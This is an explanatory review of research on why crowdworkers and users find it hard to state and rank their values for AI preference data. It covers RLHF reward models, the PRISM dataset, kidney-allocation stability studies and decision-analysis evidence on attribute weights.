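# Why crowdworkers and users struggle to state what they value and in what order

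## What are crowdworkers and users asked to say about their values?

Companies that build AI assistants rely on human judgements to decide how they should behave. They pay crowdworkers, people who do small jobs through online platforms or contractors, to compare and rate AI answers, and they collect similar feedback from users. Researchers call the recorded judgements preference data. Many of these judgements involve values. People may have to decide whether an answer treats someone fairly, or how far honesty should give way to kindness. They often find it hard to say what they mean by a word such as fairness, and harder still to say which value should take priority when two conflict. This is partly because of what developers ask them.

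*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical task, run for the chipmaker NVIDIA. An annotator (a worker who judges or labels data) reads a conversation between a user and an AI model, then two possible next answers from different models. The annotator picks one of six options, ranging from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or rejects both as invalid. The annotator also justifies the choice in 10 to 50 words. Annotators may search the web to check a fact but may not consult a language model. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part, and at least three of them judged each pair.

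For each pair, the researchers then averaged the three judgements that were closest together. If even those three were too far apart, they discarded the pair, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. This is sensible for questions about computer code, but when the question is about values, a pair that people disagree on may be the most informative one in the set.

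### From a choice to a trained model

Developers use this kind of preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 papers and describes the usual method. Developers start with a language model trained on a large body of text, and often then on examples of good answers. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and crowdworkers say which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model takes the place of crowdworkers here because no workforce could read everything a model writes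 during training.

Developers can reward correct answers directly when a computer can check them, as in mathematics or programming. As Wang and colleagues point out, a computer can't check whether a story is engaging, so human preferences still matter. The same is true of most questions about values.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It ties the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B to the difference between their scores, r_A and r_B:

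P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In a hypothetical case from *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024), someone asks for advice about stress. Answer A offers sympathy and encouragement, and answer B offers practical ways of coping. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 about 95. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 lead to the same prediction as 2 and 1. Training starts with the choices workers made and adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible.

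The reward model gives each answer one number, so the fitted gap between two answers is the same whether 73 people in 100 always want sympathy and 27 never do, or all 100 waver and each picks sympathy about three times in four. The data also leave out people's reasons. Arzberger and colleagues imagine a worker who picked the sympathetic answer while under acute stress, which nobody recorded. They conclude that RLHF would treat the choice as a preference for sympathy in all situations. This is a little too strong, since the reward model also takes the prompt as input, and the choice should mainly affect how it scores answers to similar requests. But among those requests, nothing in the data distinguishes a person who needs comfort from one who needs a plan.

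### Six ways of asking

A side-by-side choice is only one way to collect such judgements. In some methods, people are asked to state their value hierarchy, meaning the order of importance they give to conflicting values, while in others analysts have to work it out.

| Way of asking | What the person provides | Where a value hierarchy would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | The better of two answers, sometimes with a strength | Analysts infer it from many choices |
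| Rating scale | A score for a whole answer, or for one quality of it | Analysts infer it from many scores |
| Importance ratings | A number for how much each named quality matters | The person states it, though ties can leave gaps |
| Free text | A reason, a comment or a description of good behaviour | The person may volunteer it |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one answer | Analysts infer it, from very little |
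| Custom instructions | A standing request about how the assistant should behave | The user may volunteer it |

Pairwise choice is still used. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants used a five-point scale to show which of two answers they would rather receive, and could add a note. Other projects have people rank four answers at once, or as many as nine. Most of those that Kirk and colleagues reviewed gave workers no way to say that every answer was bad. Some researchers combine methods. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), people scored answers from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of answers to the same question.

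Analysts infer a hierarchy from choices in which a person must give up some of one quality to get more of another. If someone keeps choosing a kinder answer over a franker one, kindness seems to matter more to that person. An inferred weight is the importance that analysts estimate in this way. Estimating it takes many such choices, because analysts can't tell which quality matters more when someone picks an answer that is both kinder and franker.

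Developers can also rank some values themselves before asking anyone else. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), workers first scored each answer separately on factual grounding, safety and format, then compared the answers overall. The workers didn't decide how much safety should count, because the developers treated it as a boundary that no other merit could offset.

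Importance ratings come closest to asking people outright for a hierarchy of values, and the answers are stated priorities. For *CoVal*, a study from OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed them prompts on which opinions differ. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt. They then rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), with numbers further from zero meaning that they cared more, and they could also write and rate their own criteria. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The criteria with positive ratings include both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds. An answer can hardly satisfy both fully. Analysts can compare the sizes of the ratings, but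 no question required participants to say which of the two should give way.

Free text lets people say more about what they value, but some of their answers are of little use. Hitzig and colleagues discarded participants' criteria that amounted to "I like this" and criteria that contradicted themselves, such as requiring the model to be neutral and also take a side.

Users of finished products also get an open-ended request in custom instructions, where they describe how they want an assistant to behave. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) note in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that people typically list broad attributes such as accurate, safe, concise or creative. A user who asks for accuracy and brevity hasn't said what the assistant should do when an accurate answer has to be long.

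### PRISM: stated priorities and ratings from the same people

To test whether people's stated priorities match the weights analysts infer from their choices, researchers need both statements and choices from the same people. Most preference datasets contain only choices. The main exception is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected in late 2023 from 1,500 crowdworkers born in 75 countries (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

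The participants first filled in a survey. It included eight statements that began "It is important that an AI language model", and for each one participants moved a slider between strong disagreement and strong agreement. Seven of the statements concerned qualities that an answer can have:

- reflecting the person's own values or cultural perspective
- being factual and informative
- being well written
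- being safe
- covering several viewpoints
- being creative
- being helpful

The eighth item concerned personalisation. The software stored each position as a number from 0 to 100 but hid it so that participants would not anchor on their earlier numbers. Participants also described their own values in free text and wrote a short "constitution" of principles that an AI model should always follow.

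Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 went on to talk with AI models, usually in six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a subject that divides people in their community or country. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", again without seeing a number, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. They then used two more sets of sliders, covering the same seven qualities, to record how well the top-rated answer had done on each quality and how much each had mattered in choosing it. Finally, they wrote a comment on the whole conversation, averaging 29 words.

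This design lets researchers compare what a person called important in general, what they rewarded, and the reason they gave. However, participants did not have to rank qualities such as safety and helpfulness against each other, and Chen and colleagues counted 37 people who gave all seven qualities exactly the same importance. All participants worked through the platform Prolific and spoke English. Kirk and colleagues recruited groups that mirror the British and American populations on age, sex and ethnicity, but the full sample still leans white, Western and educated. They also instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so the ratings mostly concern short answers from models that are now three years old.

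### Why people might struggle to answer

These methods work well only if people can express what they value, and Arzberger and colleagues doubt that people can do so easily. They apply to values an idea from feminist epistemology, a branch of philosophy which holds that what people know depends on their social position and experience. They argue that a value has no complete meaning outside a particular situation, and that it can vary in three respects.

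Hate speech illustrates three ways in which values vary. First, people differ in interpretation, or what they think a value requires in a given case. One group reads "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" as hate speech because it makes a scapegoat of a whole population, while another reads it as frustration or a political opinion. Second, the means of actualization vary, because what it takes to live up to a value changes with the circumstances. A ban on slurs would catch a direct racial attack but miss a politely worded suggestion that certain people do not belong in a community. Third, people differ in hierarchy, or how they rank their values. Two people can agree that a remark is hateful and still disagree about whether to remove it, because one of them ranks freedom of speech higher.

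Arzberger and colleagues conclude from the differences in people's values that crowdworkers and users "may struggle to articulate their concrete value interpretations and hierarchies", and they attribute this to internal and external constraints. They argue from earlier literature and invented cases in a perspective paper, and do not test the claim on any crowdworkers. Differences in values also do not show that people cannot state them, since someone may hold an unusual view of hate speech and explain it perfectly well. The differences explain why developers need people to spell out their values. To explain why people would fail to do so, Arzberger and colleagues add that much reasoning about values stays implicit, and that a value's exact meaning emerges only in the situation, so nobody could define it fully beforehand. Both are psychological claims that evidence could support or undermine.

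The paper does not define internal and external constraints. It does separate internal factors, such as experience and mood, from external ones, such as culture and friends, but these influence what a person values rather than whether they can say it. Here, an internal constraint is a limit in the person's own mind. The person may not have formed a view, may be unable to tell what drove a judgement, or may find that two values resist comparison. An external constraint comes from the task, the job or other people, as when a form offers only two buttons, the pay rewards speed, or an honest answer might give offence. For example, the stressed worker who wanted sympathy may have known exactly why but had nowhere to write it. As a rough test, a difficulty is external if it would go away when the same person had a better form, more time and nobody to please.

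In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowdworkers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement, mark the passages that had influenced them, and explain which parts of their identity lay behind the judgement. One worker marked a word in the beauty advertisement and wrote only "The use of the word exclusive", which leaves open whether she approved. Another said in a follow-up interview that she hadn't mentioned her approval of a passage because it seemed obvious. A third objected that people on low incomes might feel shut out by luxury products, but chose gender as the part of her identity behind the objection. The researchers attributed this partly to the difficulty of fitting a nuanced thought into fixed categories. But workers could choose class or socio-economic background, or add their own labels, so the form cannot be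 the whole explanation. She may have been in a hurry or chosen the most familiar label. Her comment also mentioned the pressure that beauty standards put on women, which may have been what she cared about most.

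## Do people hold a stable ranking of values that they could report?

A crowdworker who writes one vague line about fairness may have a clear view but a form that makes it hard to express, or may have no settled view at all. Psychologists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how much a person has in mind before anyone asks, mostly using surveys and gambles rather than AI answers.

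### What people might have in mind before the question

The most optimistic view is that people already hold well-formed values and only have to report them. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a reprint of a chapter that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first published in 1980, calls this an article of faith among researchers who study value judgements. On this view, people may never have put their opinions into words or numbers, but careful questions can bring those opinions out without changing them. Many psychologists who study values assume something similar. Bardi and Goodwin write that each person's values form a hierarchy of importance, and that a value's place in it shapes what the person notices and does. If so, developers only need to find a format that fits the hierarchy.

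People may hold a few basic values firmly and work out the rest when a question calls for it, a possibility Fischhoff described in *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991). Fischhoff (2005) applied this idea to environmental surveys, in which people have to derive specific values from more general ones. Crowdworkers are in a similar position. A crowdworker may be certain that nobody should suffer for their background and still have to work out on the spot how that applies to a beauty advertisement. Because there is often more than one way to work it out, the same person could reach a different answer next week.

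In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argues that people often form a preference only when they are asked for it. He compares such preferences to the pitches of a baseball umpire who says "they ain't nothing till I call them." When a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, people have no "master list" to consult, so they construct a preference from whatever the question makes salient.

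The classic evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. When gamblers had to choose, they split about evenly. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the riskier one, including 87% of the people who had chosen the safer one. Sceptical economists tried for years to eliminate these preference reversals, and eventually succeeded in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a crowdworker judging fairness usually has.

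Some people may have no opinion to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, looked at Americans who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He suggested that they fell into two groups, one with real and unchanging opinions and one answering at random. If so, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, and their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. This was almost exactly right for a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business. The other questions fitted a little less well, and a small number of people seem to have changed their minds. Researchers now call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

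In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued instead that answers are unstable because most people hold considerations on both sides of an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. On their account, someone who wavers is ambivalent rather than without a view. Zaller later conceded that his model overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape, and that citizens may be unable to articulate these in a survey. That would be a problem for anyone collecting preference data, because a person could hold a firm attitude and still give poor answers to questions that don't capture it.

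Asking people the same thing twice can test these accounts. Someone who reads answers off a stored ranking should repeat them, apart from occasional mistakes. Someone who derives answers from a few basic values should repeat the easy ones but be less consistent where those values conflict. Constructed preferences should change with the wording or setting of the question. Non-attitudes should produce answers that vary at random, even when the wording and setting stay the same. The same person may have a firm view on one subject and none on another.

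### Values without reasons

Even a person who always gives the same answer may be unable to explain it. Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, suspected that most people have never needed to defend their values, because these beliefs are widely shared and rarely questioned. For example, people seldom have to argue that equality is good, so few have arguments ready for it.

In their first experiment, Maio and Olson asked people to analyse their reasons for particular values, and the values changed. If participants had already had good reasons in mind, analysing them should have left the values roughly the same. In a second experiment, analysing reasons changed people's values only when the researchers hadn't supplied supporting reasons. This makes it more likely that a lack of reasons, rather than reflection alone, caused the change.

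A third experiment gives some grounds for doubting that people's values after reflection are the truer ones. It compared how well people's value ratings predicted their attitudes on related issues. Ratings given after analysing reasons predicted attitudes less well than ratings given without analysis, but only among high self-monitors, people who adjust their behaviour to the company they are in. Perhaps they looked for reasons that would sound good to others.

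People can still hold truisms strongly. Maio (2002), in *Values*, gives the example of abortion, which some people oppose in the name of the sanctity of life and others defend in the name of freedom. Both sides feel strongly, but when he wrote, researchers had only recently begun to study the reasoning behind such values. A crowdworker could be sure that fairness matters and rate it highly every time, yet have no reason to write in the comment box. If the form asks for a rationale before the rating, writing one may change the rating.

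### Choosing between the same kidney patients

Most AI tasks never show a worker the same item twice, so the best evidence on whether moral judgements are stable comes from research on hypothetical kidney allocation. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' left-right position and the order of the facts about them to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They ran two studies and analysed only people who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

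Three of the repeated pairs were easy and three were meant to be hard. In one hard pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The other would gain 20 years of life, had no dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. Choices between them split 53 to 47.

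The researchers measure a participant's stability on a pair as the percentage of showings in which the participant made his or her more frequent choice. Choosing the same patient eight times out of ten gives 80%. The lowest possible score is 50%, for an even split. Someone who tossed a coin would usually score a little higher, because the tosses usually don't split evenly. The expected score for coin-tossing is about 62% over ten showings and 59% over twenty, which was the most times anyone saw a pair in the second study.

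Average stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs. On the hard pairs in the second study it was between 86% and 88%, so people departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put this rate at about 10–18% across the two studies. People were far more consistent than chance, but only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on every repeated pair, and a few split their answers evenly.

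A one-off survey is also less reliable than these percentages make it seem. If someone chooses a particular patient 86% of the time and each answer is independent of the last, their answers to the same question on two occasions will differ about 24% of the time, because either answer could be the exception.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the wavering. In the second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the others. Participants wavered most when the two patients scored almost equally on weights the researchers had fitted to each participant's choices. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick either without being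 inconsistent, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients will still care which one is picked.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with up to five sessions, using the same measure of stability, which they call response stability. Of 1,410 participants, they analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Dropouts may well have been less careful than those who stayed, so the results could make people look steadier than they are.

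On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were evenly split. They were again less consistent on close calls. In this study, the researchers estimated closeness using only the pairs that were not repeated, so the link can't have come from using the same answers to measure both closeness and consistency.

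### Do people start weighing things differently?

Repeated pairs show whether an answer changes. They don't show whether the person has started to weigh the facts differently. To find out, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. A model of this kind estimates how much each fact, such as years of life gained, counted in that person's decisions. The researchers then had the models from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients and checked how often they agreed. Any two models will agree some of the time by luck, so the measure of model stability corrects for this:

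MS = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and chance would give 50%, model stability is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.7. Identical predictions would score 1, and chance-level agreement would score 0.

Models from two sessions agreed slightly less when the gap between the sessions was longer (a rank correlation of −0.12). Model stability is also harder to interpret than response stability. Sixty choices can't determine the weights of eight facts exactly, so two models of the same person would differ somewhat even if the person had not changed.

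Boerstler and colleagues had checked how much disagreement the fitting itself could produce in their second study. They simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, and fitted a separate model to each session's choices. These models matched on about 89% of pairs. Real people's models matched from session to session on about 80%, and models of different people matched on 73%. So fitting could account for roughly half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. Fitting errors can't easily explain the trend over time in the later study, because they should be just as large for sessions two days apart as for sessions a week apart.

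Keswani and colleagues also split participants at the median on both measures, which left 147 people stable on both and 153 unstable on both. A median split labels about half of any group unstable, however steady its members are, so these numbers don't measure how common instability is. People with stable answers relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on, and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models used many facts throughout and hardly changed how much each one counted. The people who were unstable on both measures also used many facts, but kept changing the weights.

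The kidney results rule out both a complete ranking and a lack of any views, at least for this task. People with a complete ranking would waver less on the hard pairs, and people with no views would waver far more. The results best fit Fischhoff's middle position, that people have a few firm values, which settle the easy cases but have to be worked through in the hard ones. People who waver on a hard pair could still have a looser kind of stable ranking. Someone may always rank years of life above waiting time without knowing how many extra years should outweigh a longer wait.

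The participants in both studies were also lay people making hypothetical choices over days or weeks. Doctors might choose more consistently, and almost anyone's choices might change more over several years.

### Rating the same AI answer more than once

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of repeated questions to AI preference data. It divides responses into four types according to what produced them. The examples in the table come from the PRISM conversations, and each row shows one person's ratings of the same answer to the same message.

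| Type of response | What lies behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | "Hello" met with a friendly greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot, which depends on what stands out | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion about the task, or inattention | An answer that merely repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
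| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may still be loosely formed | An answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 |

The researchers suggest treating each type of response differently. Developers should leave out non-attitudes, or at least give them less weight, and should fix the task when they find artefacts. Constructed preferences carry some information but may not hold in another context, so developers should ask better questions to elicit them. Developers can use only genuine preferences as they are.

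Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for cases in which one person had rated two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, they found this in 136 of 683 pairs (20%), while the share for the median annotator was 56%. In *PluriHarms*, a set of harm ratings, the overall rate was 36% and the median annotator's was 37%. They conclude that inconsistency is routine and can't be attributed to a few bad annotators.

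The PRISM numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. The researchers matched the users' messages but didn't at first require the AI's answers to match. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical messages, but 70 of those had different answers, and rating different answers differently isn't evidence of inconsistency.

In an appendix to the paper, 55% of 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM are inconsistent. The rate is almost the same whether the messages have to be loosely similar or identical, which would be odd if small changes in wording caused the inconsistency. Since PRISM participants rated several answers to each opening message, many of these pairs are probably different answers to the same message. If so, the 55% mostly reflects how often people thought one answer was clearly better than another. The 56% for the median annotator probably has the same explanation, since it is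 so close.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had given the same answer, to the same message and from the same model, ratings at least 15 points apart. They read each case and classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but loosely formed preference. As they acknowledge, they selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

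Of the 44 cases, 18 were greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries, eight were factual questions, and only four concerned values. The researchers classed none of those four as non-attitudes. This partly reflects the method, since they called a case a non-attitude when they couldn't think of a sensible preference someone might have about it. Still, the examples show that people lack fixed opinions about pleasantries such as "Hi there! How can I help you today?", but not that they lack opinions about values such as fairness.

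Even the ratings of the greeting may be weaker evidence against a stable ranking than they seem. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the same person might have rated one greeting for warmth and another for usefulness. Someone with consistent preferences might also rate a plain greeting 100 next to a garbled reply and 50 next to a friendlier one, though a rating of 10 is harder to explain.

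### Two ways to ask about a reactor

*PluriHarms* (2026) avoids some of these problems because its 100 annotators rated how harmful users' requests were and did not have to compare AI answers. The dataset covers 150 requests, chosen to include many that people disagree about. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests. They judged the requests equivalent in three pairs and one request worse in the other four, for example because it concerned younger children. The overall figure of 36% counts rating gaps of 15 points or more in all seven pairs, including the four in which the researchers expected a difference.

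When two requests were supposedly equivalent, 17% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. When one request was supposedly worse, 8% of paired ratings differed by more than 15 points in the wrong direction. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a stray cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. These ratings are hard to explain with any moral outlook.

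In one example, the same annotator gave two requests about a nuclear reactor harm ratings of 100 and 0. The request rated 100 was for steps to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity while ignoring alarms. The request rated 0 was for a plan to maximise power output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat the requests as identical and take the gap as evidence that the annotator constructed a preference based on the wording.

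Other annotators also scored the two requests differently, giving the first 80 on average and the second 65. "Maximise power output" sounds like something a reactor operator might legitimately want, and someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could miss the danger. That annotator would lack knowledge of physics but might have entirely stable values. Still, a score of 0 is extreme for a request that mentions suppressing a shutdown system.

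A less dramatic pair is better evidence of instability. Both requests asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its security weaknesses, one by asking how a security researcher would do it and the other on behalf of someone studying the subject. The average ratings were almost the same, at 48 and 49, but 22% of annotators rated the two more than 30 points apart, some rating the first higher and some the second. Annotators didn't generally agree that either wording was worse, so they must have been reacting to different things. The requests still weren't quite the same, since only one ruled out exploiting the weaknesses, and a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

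Repeating questions also can't reveal whether annotators interpret a value the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same ratings month after month, but averaging their ratings would mix two interpretations of "helpful".

### Weak preferences and changed minds

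The standard reply to worries about wavering is that an option's appeal to a person varies from moment to moment around a steady average, as in a random-utility model. On this view, someone who chooses answer A over answer B 75% of the time has a real but weak preference for A, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry model. Developers could reasonably train on such choices. The kidney results fit this model well, since people wavered most when two patients were nearly level.

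Ghafouri and colleagues accept that repeated answers can reveal a constructed preference, as long as the person is weighing sensible considerations differently on different days. They reject this for non-attitudes, where there is no underlying preference to reveal, and for choices driven by how the options are presented. If someone picks A 75% of the time because A usually appears on the left, a model trained on those choices learns about the layout rather than the person's preference. Researchers can test for this by shuffling the order, but they still can't tell from choice rates alone whether a person who picks A half the time is indifferent, painfully torn or not thinking about it at all.

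The reply also assumes that the average stays the same, but people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. The response stability score can't detect this because it ignores the order of the answers. Someone who chooses patient A in the first five sessions and patient B in the next five scores 50%, the same as someone who alternates, even though only the first pattern looks like a change of mind rather than noise. A reversal within one session (about 22 minutes on average in the study by Keswani and colleagues) is also more likely to be noise than one that appears after several days and persists.

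Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers relied on fewer and fewer facts over time, and they suggest two possible reasons. Participants may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, in which case developers should trust the earlier choices, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later choices are better. Both would produce the same record of choices, so timing alone can't show which choices to trust. Filtering out inconsistent annotators, which changes some majority verdicts on harm, wouldn't show which explanation is right either.

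Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to know why people changed, and sensibly recommend collecting reasons along with choices. But the experiments on truisms show that someone who has never had to defend a value may change it when asked to explain it. Researchers would then have to work out whether that person had reconsidered or just had no argument ready.

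## Why is it hard to say which of two values matters more?

A crowdworker can have steady values, and good reasons for them, and still not know what to answer when asked on a form whether safety matters more than helpfulness. The question is often incomplete, because the answer depends on what the two words mean and how much of each value is at stake, and few forms specify either. For some pairs of values, there may be no answer even when the meanings and stakes are clear.

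### One word, several meanings

Crowdworkers might all agree that helpfulness matters most but mean different things by it. Ghafouri and colleagues raised this problem of different readings of "helpful". Suppose someone who has just lost a job asks an AI model for help. One answer explains how unemployment benefits work, another offers comfort, and a third lists things to do this week. Three crowdworkers could each pick a different answer as the most helpful.

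How a worker interprets a word like "helpfulness" also affects which values conflict. A worker who takes it to mean comfort will often find it at odds with honesty, while one who takes it to mean information rarely will, and may never have considered which of the two should give way. Values can also overlap. If a worker thinks dangerous advice can't be helpful, safety is already part of helpfulness, and it isn't obvious how to rank the two.

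Fairness is especially hard to rank because some of its meanings conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups take a hiring test, and 60 pass in one group and 40 in the other. An employer who hires everyone who passes treats equal scores equally but takes more people from the first group. An employer who hires 50 from each group equalises the outcome but needs two different pass marks. People defend both policies as fair. If a form asks whether fairness matters more than hiring the people with the best scores, the two goals hardly conflict when fairness means using one pass mark, but they clearly do when it means hiring equally from each group. Two workers who rank them differently may therefore disagree only about what "fairness" means.

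Psychologists who design tests say a question has measurement invariance when it works the same way for everyone who answers it. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that developers should handle a disagreement between annotators differently depending on whether the question has this property. If two groups of annotators want different things, it may make sense to give them different models. If they want the same thing but read the question differently, developers should rewrite the question. To find out which is happening, researchers can interview annotators about what they took a word to mean, or look for items that one group answers unusually given its answers to the other items.

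### Importance depends on what is at stake

People who read the words in the same way can still be unable to rank the values without more information. Suppose someone judges answers to medical questions by this formula:

V = 3 × (risk points avoided) + 1 × (useful facts)

A person might value avoiding one point of risk as much as three useful facts. If a cautious answer avoids 10 more risk points than an informative one, and the informative one has 5 more facts, the person will prefer the cautious answer, because avoiding that risk is worth 30 facts to them. If the cautious answer avoids only 1 more risk point and the informative one has 12 more facts, they will prefer the informative one, because avoiding that risk is worth only 3 facts. They trade risk for facts at the same rate in both cases, but anyone who asked only which value mattered more would think their priorities had reversed.

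The numbers 3 and 1 don't show that safety matters more in general either, because they depend on the units. Counting facts by the dozen would turn the 1 into a 12 without changing any choice.

Decision analysts help people choose between options that differ in several qualities, such as price and safety. They call each quality an attribute, and the gap between the worst and best option its range. They usually score each attribute from 0 for the worst option to 10 or 100 for the best, so an attribute's weight should shrink when its range does. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber found that people adjust their weights in the right direction but not far enough. They devised an index that is 1 when people adjust fully and 0 when they don't adjust at all. Their results ran from 0.17 to 0.75 and averaged 0.34, according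 to Monat's review of such experiments in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (2009).

The way people are asked to weigh attributes greatly affects how much their answers reflect each attribute's range. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods using an index of range sensitivity. When people directly rated how important each attribute was, they practically ignored the range, and the index was 0.12. It was 0.62 with swing weighting, in which people judge how much an improvement from worst to best on each attribute would matter to them, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when people had to say how much of one attribute they would give up for another. The PRISM sliders ask for direct importance ratings, the method least sensitive to range.

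Monat uses an imaginary car buyer to show what can go wrong. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars under consideration include a $16,100 Accord, which is the best on everything except price, and a $15,900 Cavalier, which is the worst or joint worst on everything except price. When each attribute is scored from 0 to 10 across the three cars, the Cavalier beats the Accord by 7 points to 3, although it is only $200 cheaper. Fully adjusting the weights for each attribute's range cuts the weight of price to about 0.18, and the Accord wins by 8.2 to 1.8. But if the buyer adjusts only as much as Fischer's participants did with swing weighting, price keeps a weight of about 0.51 and the Cavalier still wins, by 5.1 to 4.9.

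The buyer hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Monat argues that people have a general sense of how much price matters, formed over years of buying things, and reasonably refuse to revise it because three cars happen to cost about the same. On this view, the analyst is wrong to apply a general weight to a $200 gap. Some of the experiments Monat reviews fit this view well. Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron found no sensitivity to range in five of six experiments. The exception used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill that participants couldn't relate to anything they knew, so they could judge only by the range they were shown.

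Other evidence is less favourable to Monat. In another experiment, students did change their weights when the apartments they were considering had a wider or narrower range of rents. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on people's intuitive range were no better than weights elicited over other ranges, although they should have been better if people have a stable general scale in mind.

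Developers can't apply a general importance rating directly to a choice between two answers. A PRISM participant who rated safety 100 may have been thinking of the whole range from harmless answers to lethal ones. The rating is weak evidence of how much that person cares about the difference between two answers that are both nearly safe.

### Longer lists get more weight

How much importance people give a value also depends on how finely a form divides it. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes in total. People gave significantly more weight to an objective when it was described in more detail. Weber and colleagues think the extra detail makes an objective stand out and come to mind more easily. The effect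 was somewhat smaller when they inferred the weights from people's judgements of whole options.

Neglecting ranges, or how much is at stake in each value, could produce the same result. If "safety" is split into avoiding injury, protecting privacy and not encouraging crime, each part has less at stake than the whole. If people don't reduce the weights enough to match, the parts together get more weight than safety would have as a single value. PRISM has one slider for safety and several for qualities that make an answer useful or pleasant to read. A survey with several sliders for safety and one for those qualities might well have made the same people seem more concerned about safety.

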